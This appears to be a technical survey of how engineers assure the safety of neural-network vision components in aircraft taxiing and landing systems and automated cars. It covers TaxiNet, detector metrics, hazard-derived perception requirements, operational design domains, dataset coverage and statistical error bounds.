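# Safety assurance of learned vision components in aircraft and automated driving

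## Learned vision components and why they are hard to assure

A learned vision component is a neural network, with its input and output processing, that turns camera images into estimates for the rest of a vehicle to use. The network multiplies pixel values by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through simple functions, and repeats this on the results, layer after layer, until a few output numbers remain. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights. It adjusts them over many passes through a collection of labelled images until the outputs come close to the labels.

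Cars on public roads already use learned vision components to find lanes, vehicles and people. Commercial aviation has been slower to adopt them. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw reported in *ML meets aerospace* in 2024 that commercial aircraft carried no AI components, not even in their entertainment systems. Before an aircraft or car may depend on a component, the component's developer has to produce evidence that the aircraft or car will be acceptably safe with it. This work is called safety assurance, and its established methods assume that somebody wrote down the software's behaviour.

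### From an image to a movement

A camera on a moving vehicle takes an image, and the network uses it to estimate, for example, that the vehicle is 1.2 m to one side of a painted line. Many systems then apply a filter, which combines the new estimate with earlier ones and with the vehicle's known motion to reduce the effect of a single bad image. A controller converts the result into a steering or braking command. The vehicle moves, and the camera takes its next image from a slightly different place. Because of this cycle, called the closed loop, an error in one estimate affects which images come next. A score on a fixed set of images cannot measure this effect.

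TaxiNet, a small and much-studied case, is an experimental system for keeping an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway or runway. Boeing developed it for a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes its design. A camera on the right wing faces forward. From each image, a neural network computes the cross-track error (the sideways distance from the centre line) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's heading and the line). A handwritten controller converts these errors into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the line.

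*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) examines a version of the network that has 24 layers and takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. On 11,108 images, its estimates differed from the true cross-track error by an average of 1.185 m and from the true heading error by an average of 7.86 degrees.

Whether errors of that size matter depends on the controller and on how the errors follow one another. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give a steering law and a motion model for a simulated Cessna Caravan that are simple enough to work through by hand:

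$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$$

$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi$$

Here $p$ and $\theta$ are the true cross-track and heading errors, $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ are the network's estimates of them, and $\phi$ is the steering angle. The speed $v$ is 5 m/s, and the distance $L$ between the front and back wheels is 5 m. The steering law uses metres for distances and degrees for angles. We assume the camera delivers one image a second, the rate Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) used with the same aircraft in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*.

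Suppose the aircraft is rolling exactly along the line when the network wrongly estimates, from a single image, that it is 2 m to one side. The controller steers by 1.48 degrees, and the aircraft turns slightly away from the line. The next estimates are correct, so the controller steers back, and the aircraft strays by about 0.24 m at most. If the network instead makes the same 2 m error in every image, the aircraft settles where the estimated distance is zero, which is 2 m off the line and outside Boeing's limit.

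A steady heading error can do more harm. The aircraft stops drifting only when the two terms of the steering law cancel, so each degree of constant error shifts the position where it settles by 0.44/0.74, or about 0.6 m. A constant error of 7.86 degrees would hold it 4.7 m from the line. These figures don't predict the real system's behaviour, because TaxiNet's average error is not a constant bias and Boeing's controller may not follow this law. But they show that the same average error can produce very different paths, which is why researchers have tested and analysed TaxiNet in the closed loop.

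### Several networks, one name

Results for one "TaxiNet" network may not hold for another. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) uses a network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters for the same task and image size. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a different network, which takes images of 320 by 240 pixels and has 15 discrete output states instead of continuous distances and angles.

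TinyTaxiNet, by Julian and colleagues, provides the greatest contrast. They crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose, convert the picture to greyscale, and divide it into 128 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. In each block they average the 16 brightest pixels, which preserves the paint. They then shift all values so that the mean is 0.5, which reduces the effect of changing light. The resulting image is 16 by 8 pixels, and the network that processes it has only 32 neurons in its hidden layers.

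The network's designers kept it small partly so that verification software could analyse it quickly. Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues call it TinyNet in *Case Study*, where they studied it alongside Boeing's 24-layer network and found that existing solvers could not handle the larger one. Their formal proofs therefore cover only the small network, as do those of Katz and colleagues. Readers who see a claim that somebody has "verified TaxiNet" should check which network it was. The task is still used as a benchmark, most recently in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026).

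Boeing (2025) describes later trials of automated taxiing with a real aircraft, a Cessna, at a NASA facility in California. Pilots were aboard, but their hands were mostly off the controls. In the taxi concept that Boeing is studying with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the learned component has to detect and classify objects as well as painted markings, a different kind of output that is standard in automated driving.

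### How an object detector produces its output

An object detector computes many candidate boxes from one image, often thousands. Each candidate has four numbers for the position and size of a rectangle, and a score between 0 and 1 for every class on a fixed list, such as pedestrian, cyclist or car. The class with the highest score becomes the box's label, and that score becomes its confidence. Most candidates are useless, and ordinary program code has to remove them.

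After scoring candidate boxes, an object detector first discards those below a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses a pedestrian at dusk whose best box scores 0.45. A threshold of 0.3 keeps her box, but it also keeps more false detections, such as shadows and signposts, for which the car may brake. Because changing the threshold trades missed objects against false detections, choosing it is as much a part of safety engineering as of tuning the network.

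The network usually produces several boxes around the same person, and a further step, non-maximum suppression, removes the duplicates. The code keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes any other box of the same class that overlaps it too much. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union: the area that two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. Take two boxes, each 40 pixels wide and 100 high, one of them 10 pixels further to the right. They share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6. If the limit is 0.5, the weaker box goes. That is correct when both boxes surround one person. When they surround two people, one half hidden behind the other, the same rule deletes a real pedestrian, and the network is not at fault. (Some newer detectors produce one box per object directly and do without this step.)

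A tracker then links boxes from successive images into a path for each object, and continues the path through an image or two in which the box is missing. Designers often make the tracker wait for several detections in a row before it accepts a new object, so that the car does not brake for a brief false detection. At ten images a second, waiting for the third detection adds 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m.

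### How engineers assure ordinary software

The assurance process for conventional aviation software begins with the aircraft. Luettig and colleagues describe how safety engineers identify how a function can fail, grade each failure by its consequences, and set a maximum probability per flight hour that the design must meet. The engineers use the same analysis to assign each item a design assurance level, from A, where failure can be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Developers must provide more evidence for items at higher levels.

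The DO-178C standard specifies this evidence for software. Developers write requirements as "shall" statements and link each one to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. The links must work in both directions, so that developers can spot code with no requirement behind it. Developers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have executed. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision, and at level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can independently change the decision's outcome.

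Suppose a steering controller must not let the steering angle exceed 10 degrees. An engineer can point to the line of code that checks this limit and test it with demands of 8 and 12 degrees. If the team tested only gentle turns, the coverage report would show that the branch for demands above 10 degrees never ran. Road vehicles have their own standards and grades, but the idea is similar.

### Where the routine breaks down

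In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the helicopter and avionics engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that the links between intention, code and test are lost when a component is a neural network. They add that the network's outputs are still neither random nor unpredictable.

The first difficulty is writing a requirement that can be checked. "The detector shall find every pedestrian" refers to people, but the component receives an array of numbers, so someone would have to define which arrays contain a pedestrian. Katz and colleagues met this problem with runway images, where they would have had to define every image that looks like a runway, and *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, describes the same obstacle for road vehicles. The images cannot be listed, because the number of possible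 images of TaxiNet's size has more than 520,000 digits, and a working rule for identifying images that contain a pedestrian would itself be a pedestrian detector.

It is easier to write a requirement on the output. Kadron and colleagues, for instance, call an estimate correct if it lies within 1 m and 5 degrees of the truth, but they could not prove this property over whole regions of images because the true values for unlabelled images are unknown. In practice, the labelled data stand in for the specification. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, note that developers typically train these networks without any formal requirements. If the data omit a situation, the requirement for it is therefore missing too, and that gap is much harder to spot than one in a written document.

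Requirements are also hard to trace to specific parts of a learned network. With the layer sizes that Kadron and colleagues give, even TinyTaxiNet has 2,290 adjustable numbers, and an engineer can inspect them all without being able to say which ones implement "ignore tyre marks". A team cannot repair a single fault by editing one line either, because retraining the network to fix a failure in the early morning also changes its outputs at noon.

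Finally, structural coverage becomes almost meaningless. The program that runs a network mostly repeats multiplications and additions, with few branches, and every neuron helps process every image. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can therefore reach 100% coverage. A single photograph of a dry runway at midday would be enough, even though it would not test how the network performs in rain.

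The old methods remain useful for everything around the network, including the camera driver, the suppression of duplicate boxes and the controller. They also apply to the program that runs the network on board. Developers train networks on powerful computers and then move them to limited avionics hardware, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this move can introduce subtle differences.

### Accurate, reliable, secure and safe

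Some of the confusion in this field comes from treating accuracy, reliability and safety as near-synonyms. Accuracy is how close the estimates are to the truth, reliability is whether the system keeps doing its job, and safety concerns harm. Asaadi and colleagues count it as a reliability failure when a taxiing aircraft strays more than 2 m from the centre line, and as a safety failure when it runs off the side of the pavement.

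A safety limit can easily apply to the wrong quantity. Kadron and colleagues used a safety property from their industrial partner that required the network's reported cross-track error to be at most 10 m. The larger network's code already prevented it from reporting more than 10 m, so it would satisfy the property on every image, including one from an aircraft that had left the runway.

Security concerns deliberate attack. Worn paint and a false line painted on purpose may produce the same wrong estimate, but an attacker looks for the weakest case, so an error rate measured in ordinary conditions is a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed.

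A component failure also differs from a system failure. A detector can miss a pedestrian in one image without the car failing, if the tracker bridges the gap. The car can also brake late even when every bounding box is correct. To locate the fault in TaxiNet, Fremont and colleagues took simulated runs in which the aircraft failed to follow the line, replaced the network's estimates with the true values, and ran them again. Every failure disappeared, so the controller had not caused them.

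### The operational design domain

No one can show that a component works everywhere, so developers state the conditions in which it is supposed to work, called the operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for driving automation, and mentions restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and road or traffic features. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a driverless vehicle that operates only within a set area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. In aviation, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that developers must define a domain for the learned component itself, which guides what data they collect.

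Under guidance from the University of York, a developer should show that the vehicle is safe within the stated conditions of its operating domain, that it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state, for instance by returning control to a driver. A developer who cannot show this may have to narrow the domain.

Narrowing the operating conditions helps, but a written description of them still does not fully specify the images the network will receive. When Fremont and colleagues modelled TaxiNet's normal operating conditions, they included the hours from 6 am to 6 pm, several kinds of cloud, dry and rainy weather, and starting points up to 8 m from the centre line. A clear afternoon is well within those conditions, but it also brings the aircraft's own shadow into the image, which turned out to cause errors in the network's output.

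Within a stated domain, the evidence must show which errors matter, since missing a pedestrian in the car's path is more dangerous than missing one behind a fence. It must also show how often those errors occur, whether they come singly or in long runs, and how they affect the vehicle. A wrong estimate may cause a deviation of 0.24 m if it is brief, or 2 m if it persists. Finally, the evidence must show whether anything on board can catch the remaining errors before the controller acts on them.

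## Which perception errors are dangerous

A perception requirement limits the size, frequency and duration of a component's errors under stated conditions. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work on pedestrian crossings that began with the rule that a car must stop for a crossing pedestrian. From this rule, the engineers derived a requirement that the detector place pedestrians within 50 cm of their actual position. A test team can check that limit on labelled images. Most published results for detectors, however, are general accuracy scores that are not derived from a hazard.

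### What the standard scores count

Testers score an object detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. A detection counts as correct if the two boxes overlap enough. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.5 and 0.7 as the usual thresholds for this overlap, measured as intersection over union. A box with an overlap of 0.6 is therefore correct on a benchmark that uses 0.5, but on one that uses 0.7 it counts as both a false detection and a missed object.

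Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct detections, $FP$ the number of false detections and $FN$ the number of missed objects. Suppose the test images contain four pedestrians and the detector outputs five boxes. The table lists the boxes from highest to lowest confidence. Each row gives the precision and recall from keeping that box and all those above it.

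| Confidence | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector keeps four boxes, and its precision and recall are both 0.75. Average precision does not depend on a single threshold. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, which benchmarks usually smooth by taking, at each recall, the highest precision at that recall or above. In this example the smoothed precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5 and 0.75 from there up to a recall of 0.75. Beyond that it is zero, because no threshold finds the fourth pedestrian. The area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all classes, so if the same detector scores 0.81 on cars, its mAP for the two classes is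 0.75.

None of these formulas includes an object's position or the automated car's speed. For example, suppose two detectors are tested on ten cars and ten pedestrians, and neither makes a false detection. One misses a parked car 80 m away. The other misses a pedestrian standing 10 m ahead in the automated car's lane, whom the car would reach in 1.2 seconds at 30 km/h. Both detectors have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.95 and an mAP of 0.95.

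### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Two centre-line regressors can have the same average error and still differ in a similar way. Suppose one regressor's estimates of cross-track error are off by +1 m and −1 m in alternate images, and the other's are off by +1 m in every image. Both have a mean absolute error of 1 m. The steering law and motion model for the simulated Cessna, run at one image a second, give the effect of each error pattern on an aircraft that starts on the centre line.

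With the alternating error, each steering command largely cancels the one before, so the aircraft strays by about 8 cm at most and ends up weaving 2 cm to either side of the line. With the constant error, it is 0.84 m off the line after ten seconds and settles at 1 m. Ranking the regressors by the standard deviation of the error, another common measure, would even put the worse one first, since the standard deviation is zero for the constant error and 1 m for the alternating one.

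Averaging the signed errors separates the two cases only over a short stretch of driving, because over a whole test set a steady error to the left on one taxiway can cancel a steady error to the right on another. A useful requirement would therefore limit both the size of single errors and the signed average over any few seconds of a run. How tight the limit must be depends on the controller. Engineers can specify this exactly with a perception contract, which is a limit on perception error within which they can prove that the controller keeps the vehicle safe.

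### From a hazard to a number of missed images

Developers of road vehicles usually begin with a hazard analysis, rating each possible failure by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and by whether a driver could still prevent the harm. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies this method, from the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, to a camera perception network. One hazard it identifies is a delayed output that keeps the car from braking in time, when no driver could take over quickly enough. The resulting safety goal is that perception information must arrive within safety-critical deadlines, but the paper does not specify a time limit.

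Salay and colleagues show how to calculate how long a detector can miss an object before a collision becomes unavoidable. In their case study, a car travelling at 11.11 m/s (40 km/h) approaches a stopped car. A car with speed $v$ and deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. Comfortable braking, at 2.01 m/s², takes 30.7 m, and the car should stop 4 m short, so the detector should find the stopped car at 34.7 m. Emergency braking, at 2.86 m/s², takes 21.6 m. Without braking, the car travels from 34.7 m to 21.6 m away in 1.2 seconds. At ten images a second, the detector can miss the stopped car in the first 11 images, or in the first nine if the tracker waits for three detections in a row. Any delay in the computer or the brakes reduces these numbers.

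The detector may also find the stopped car and then lose it, a case Salay and colleagues analyse in detail. The driving system then treats the road as clear and may accelerate at up to 3.02 m/s². In the worst case they found, this happens 19.65 m from the stopped car, when the approaching car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. After 0.48 seconds, the approaching car is travelling at 9.4 m/s with 15.5 m left, just enough for an emergency stop, which takes 15.4 m. This interruption lasts five images. The tracker drops an object only after nine misses in a row, so a dangerous interruption takes at least 14 misses.

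They then estimated how often an approach would include at least 14 misses, using a lidar detector, though the calculation would be the same for a camera. On street scenes from the KITTI dataset, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 uncrowded scenes and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Adding a margin for sampling error raised these rates to 6.7% and 11%. An approach lasts 55 images at most. If misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 is about 1 in 87,000 in uncrowded scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones. Weighting these chances by how common each type of scene is gives about 1 in 10,000 approaches overall.

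The study assumes one such approach every 500 m, so the bound allows up to one crash every 5,000 km. The bound is cautious because it counts 14 scattered misses as a crash even if the tracker would have bridged them. Crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of the bound, although the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower there, because the 67 images of these scenes leave a wide margin for sampling error. Collecting more images of crowded streets may therefore be the easiest way to improve the bound.

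Assuming that misses are independent is much less cautious. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably keep missing it. In the extreme case, the 5.2% of missed detections would all come from cars that the detector never recognises. The dangerous pattern would then occur in about one approach in 19, with the same miss rate per image. A requirement should therefore limit the length of runs of misses as well as the miss rate, which cannot distinguish these cases on its own.

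### Scores that weight errors by danger

Deriving a separate requirement for every hazard takes a lot of work, so several groups have instead tried to build the danger into a single score. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020) describes one such score. The method predicts where each road user will be during the time the car needs to brake. If a missed object comes too close, the method estimates the impact speed and multiplies the detector's score by a factor for the likely harm: 0.9 for almost none, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death. In one KITTI scene, sped up so that a collision would follow, a detector found five of nine objects and made no false detections, which gave it 100% precision and 56% recall. Its safety score was zero because one of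 the objects it missed was a cyclist in the car's path.

The safety score can rank detectors differently from mAP. On the KITTI recordings, Faster-RCNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3, 0.64 against 0.51, but a slightly lower safety score, 0.46 against 0.48. On a simulated country road, a third detector, RRC, had an mAP of only 0.14 but a safety score of 0.79, because the object it tended to miss was too far away to matter.

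The same research group published a successor, EPSM, in December 2025. It gives each object a weight equal to its criticality (how close it is to a collision with the car) multiplied by the severity of that collision. For vehicles, criticality depends mainly on the time to collision $T$, in seconds:

$$C = \frac{1}{1+e^{3(T-2.5)}}$$

This gives 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. Severity is estimated from statistical models of real accidents, which for pedestrians use the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. The score counts the worst case 16 times and the next worst four times, so many harmless correct detections cannot outweigh one dangerous miss. The final result also includes a separate score for lane detection.

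In one intersection example, the system does not detect a car approaching from the left. As the two cars converge over 28 images, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the standard F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Gamerdinger and colleagues also scored 4,995 images from 159 simulated accidents. Mean recall was 0.95, but the final safety score averaged 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its lowest value was 0.012.

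The detections in these experiments came from statistical sensor models, not neural networks, so the results show how the score behaves but not how safe any real detector is. The weights are also partly a matter of judgement. For pedestrians, the metric sets criticality to 1 inside a circle whose radius is the distance they could walk in four seconds, about 5 to 6 m. The circle is the same size whatever the car's speed, and the pedestrian 10 m ahead in the earlier example would be outside it.

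### Boxes that are wrong on the safe side

Even when a detector finds an object, the direction of its position error matters. Suppose a truck occupies the stretch of road from 10 to 20 m ahead. One detector's box runs from 9 to 19 m, and another's runs from 11 to 21 m. Both have an intersection over union of 0.82, but the second box leaves out the nearest metre of the truck, so the planner treats that metre as free road.

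*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that checks whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car, and whether the box's near side is no farther from the car than the object's. The paper also reports the group's earlier simulation study, which compared detectors' scores with how often the simulated car crashed. The strength of the correlation was 0.699 for mAP and 0.925 for a score that combined the new measure with the usual score of nuScenes, a driving dataset. This is better evidence than EPSM has, because it relates the score to collisions in a closed loop, but it does not prove that raising a detector's score will reduce crashes.

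For training, Liao and colleagues use a modified overlap that gives more weight to the near side of the object. A point at distance $\rho$ from the car gets the weight $(\rho_c/\rho)^\alpha$, where $\rho_c$ is the distance to the object's centre. With $\alpha = 2$, the front of the truck in the example counts four times as much as its back. If we ignore the truck's width, the modified overlap is 0.87 for the box that is too close and 0.75 for the one that is too far away. They added this overlap to the loss, the quantity that the training program tries to reduce, and trained two camera-based detectors further. The combined safety score rose from 64.2 to 65.4 for one and from 64.1 to 64.8 for the other. Their accuracy, measured by mAP, also rose slightly.

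### Requirements based on human vision

A different approach bases the requirement on human performance. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that if a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the network's either. About 2,000 people looked at images for 0.2 seconds each and decided whether they contained a car. The researchers had altered some of the images in one of eight ways, such as adding frost, blur or noise. For each kind of change, they measured how strong it could become before people's performance fell significantly. They require a network to perform as well on images altered up to that strength as it does on the originals.

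None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some came close. With added noise, for example, the accuracy of the widely used network ResNet50 fell by less than half a percentage point. The requirements are also purely relative. In Hu and colleagues' example, a network passes if it recognises one car in three both before and after a change in brightness. Developers can use a human baseline to identify which conditions a detector should handle, but they still need a hazard analysis to decide how many errors are acceptable.

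In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024), Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues tried to write the requirement itself in human terms. They used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers, and an image's list is similar to the list for a caption that fits it. They fitted a linear conversion from an image classifier's internal numbers to CLIP's, which let them test rules such as "if the output is 'truck', the image is closer to 'wheels' than to 'ears'".

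Since the last stage of their classifier was a single linear layer, a solver could check such a rule in seconds for a whole range of internal values. However, the rules held only in small regions. Three regions had no violations, and each contained just one valid input. Any proof also depends on CLIP identifying wheels as a person would. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) used the same concepts to detect wrong outputs with about 80% accuracy. Both studies used a set of everyday photographs in ten classes. Neither addressed driving, where a requirement must also cover an object's position and distance.

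### Networks that output only a path

An end-to-end driving network is a single trained model that turns camera images into a planned path or control commands. If it never outputs a pedestrian's position, nobody can require that position to be correct within 50 cm. This is a serious objection to perception requirements because developers are increasingly interested in such networks.

Many end-to-end networks do produce boxes along the way. SparseDrive learns to detect and track objects at the same time as it learns to plan. When Liao and colleagues added their safety-weighted overlap to its training, the collision rate of its planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. The standard detection score fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a developer who relied on it would have chosen the version with more collisions. The test used recorded drives, in which the planned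 path cannot change what the camera sees next. Even correct boxes do not guarantee a safe path, because the planning part of such a network can use internal information that the boxes do not contain.

Developers can instead place the requirement on the path. A hazard analysis already starts from the vehicle's behaviour, and the braking calculation gives the distance from a stopped car at which the planned path must have the vehicle start braking. But the evidence is harder to collect. A test team can count missed detections in thousands of stored images, while dangerous paths are rarer and depend on how the car has been moving. Faults are also harder to locate if the network never outputs a position estimate, because engineers then cannot replace the estimate with the true value, the way Fremont and colleagues did for TaxiNet.

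## What test data can show

A test team checks a requirement, such as a limit on how often a detector misses the car ahead, by running the network on labelled images and counting its errors. The result depends on which images the team chose and how many.

### Completeness and representativeness

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, take two requirements for datasets from emerging aviation guidance. A dataset is complete if it covers the operational design domain according to stated criteria, which roughly means that it contains every relevant condition. It is representative if it covers the full range of each parameter that defines the domain and each parameter's values follow a specified distribution, so that, roughly, each condition appears as often as it does in operation.

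One test set can rarely both estimate the failure rate in operation and reveal failures in rare conditions. Suppose glare from a low sun affects one landing in 1,000, and a runway detector misses the runway in 1% of ordinary images and 20% of images with glare. A representative set of 2,221 images would contain about two with glare, too few to reveal the problem. If the team replaces ordinary images until 300 show glare, it can measure the 20% miss rate, but the overall miss rate on the set rises to 3.6%, while the rate in operation is still 1.02%. The team can recover the 1.02% by measuring the two rates separately and weighting them by how common glare is, but it has to know that frequency.

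MLEAP, a two-year EU-funded project that three organisations carried out for EASA, looked for ways to measure these properties. The project's final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), describes the same trade-off: developers have to amplify rare cases for a network to learn them, which makes the data less representative. In *MLEAP*, the project's summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report that they found no tool that measures completeness or representativeness directly, and that an expert had to interpret the results of every method they tried. The underlying problem is that measuring how well a sample matches the real distribution requires knowing that distribution.

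*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) is a public dataset of images of runways as seen from a landing aircraft. The training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways, all rendered by Google Earth Studio from satellite pictures. The test set has 2,221 rendered images of 79 runways and 103 frames from videos of real landings.

Cappi and colleagues checked whether LARD was representative by comparing the training set with the test set, which they assumed faithfully represented the domain. The two sets agreed well on features such as where the runway appears in the image. But the same image generator produced most of the images in both sets, and the comparison would not reveal a condition missing from both.

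Other checks were less favourable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found that only 64% of 12,212 LARD training images were within the stated domain's range of aircraft positions and angles. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original sampling produced unrealistic landings. The new version draws positions and angles uniformly from the permitted ranges. Between 6,000 and 4,500 m from the runway, the aircraft may bank by up to 30 degrees either way, so about two-thirds of the images there have a bank of more than 10 degrees. Real airliners lined up with a runway keep their wings nearly level most of the time. The new sampling is a sensible way to cover the domain, but the average error rate on these images does not estimate the error rate on ordinary landings.

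### Parameters and their combinations

Developers describe the domain with parameters so that coverage can be checked. LARD uses six: the distance to the runway's aiming point (0.08 to 3 nautical miles), the vertical and sideways angles of the approach, and the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll. Dividing each range into five intervals gives $5^6$, or 15,625, combinations, which is more than the number of training images. Adding time of day and visibility, with five levels each, raises the total to 390,625 combinations.

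A common compromise is to cover every pair of intervals instead of every combination. With six parameters of five intervals each, 25 well-chosen images are enough. But they include only a fifth of the possible triples, so they would probably miss a fault that appears only in a steep, banked approach from far away.

Some parameters also need translating into properties that can be checked on an image. Cappi and colleagues give the example of weather, which might become a range of contrast and brightness. They also sort what an image contains by its role in recognising a runway. The outline and main markings are essential. Tyre marks help, but the detector must work without them, and the colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference. This gives testers more things to vary, but they still cannot vary what nobody thought to list, such as the aircraft's own shadow, which caused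 errors in TaxiNet.

### What counts as a corner case

Engineers use "corner case" in several senses, but in aviation it often means a situation in which two or more parameters are extreme at once. If each of LARD's six parameters is divided into five intervals, only 64 of the 15,625 combinations have every parameter in its lowest or highest interval. A uniform sample of 2,221 images would include about nine of these combinations. Ducoffe and colleagues sampled around the middle of each range, which makes them even rarer.

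In automated driving, the usual approach is a list of types: unexpected pixel values, a change of weather or place, an unknown object, a known object in an odd location, a dangerous course of events. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that such lists ignore the training data. One earlier list treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some cars on sale drive themselves only in traffic jams. They propose instead that an image $x$ with label $y$ is a corner case if its probability under the training data is close to zero:

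$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \approx 0$$

A corner case can be a new kind of object in an otherwise familiar scene or a change that affects the whole image, such as fog. If corner cases are defined relative to the training data, fog stops being one once the developers add enough foggy images to that data.

The definition is hard to apply directly, because a camera image has so many pixels that practically every new image is absent from the training data. Schmidt and colleagues therefore estimate how unusual an image is from the network's internal values or its uncertainty, so the result depends on the network and on a chosen threshold. A test team needs to look for dangerous situations as well as rare ones, because a child running out from behind a parked car may be well represented in the data and still be one of the most dangerous situations on the road.

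### What synthetic images add

Labelling synthetic images takes almost no work. Someone records the coordinates of a runway's four corners once, and software calculates where they appear in any rendered view. A team can also render approaches that would be dangerous or expensive to fly.

The choice of generator limits what the images can show. Google Earth Studio could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so Cappi and colleagues restricted the system's domain to clear daylight. Narrowing the domain was honest, but it meant that the image generator's limits determined the conditions in which the landing system was meant to work. LARD 2.0 still covers only clear weather because only two of its five image sources can simulate clouds and darkness.

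Bougacha and colleagues used the roughly 110,000 images in LARD 2.0 to test how well detectors trained on some image sources work on others. They trained five detectors on one source each, five on four sources each, and one on all five. The detector trained only on images from X-Plane, a flight simulator, did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on all other sources. A team with only X-Plane images would have seen only the good result. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average.

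They also trained a detector only on runways within the stated domain and tested it on 8,178 runways seen from just outside it. It found 57% of them. A detector also trained on such views found 95%, but was slightly less precise inside the domain. Both results come from rendered images, so they do not show how the detectors would perform with a real camera. Cappi and colleagues acknowledge that developers need evidence before accepting synthetic images as a substitute for real ones, and leave this to future work. The 103 real frames in the original LARD are too few to provide that evidence.

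### From a test score to an error rate

Suppose a team counts a TaxiNet estimate as an error if it is more than 1 m or 5 degrees from the truth. It draws $n$ images independently and measures an error rate of $\hat p$. The true rate over all the images it might have drawn is $p$. Hoeffding's bound limits the chance that the two are far apart:

$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

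For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.05, which gives the margin

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

Păsăreanu and colleagues measured TaxiNet's accuracy on 11,108 images. The margin for that many images is $\sqrt{3.69/22{,}216}$, or about 1.3 percentage points, so a measured error rate of 5% would put the true rate between 3.7% and 6.3%. This calculation is useful because it requires no knowledge of how the network works, but the margin shrinks slowly, and halving it takes four times as many images.

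When a test finds no errors, a more direct calculation gives a much tighter limit. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ correct results in a row is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, which is therefore the 95% upper limit (the "rule of three"). For 11,108 images without an error, the limit is 0.027%, or one error in 3,700 images. For LARD's 103 real frames, it would be 2.9%.

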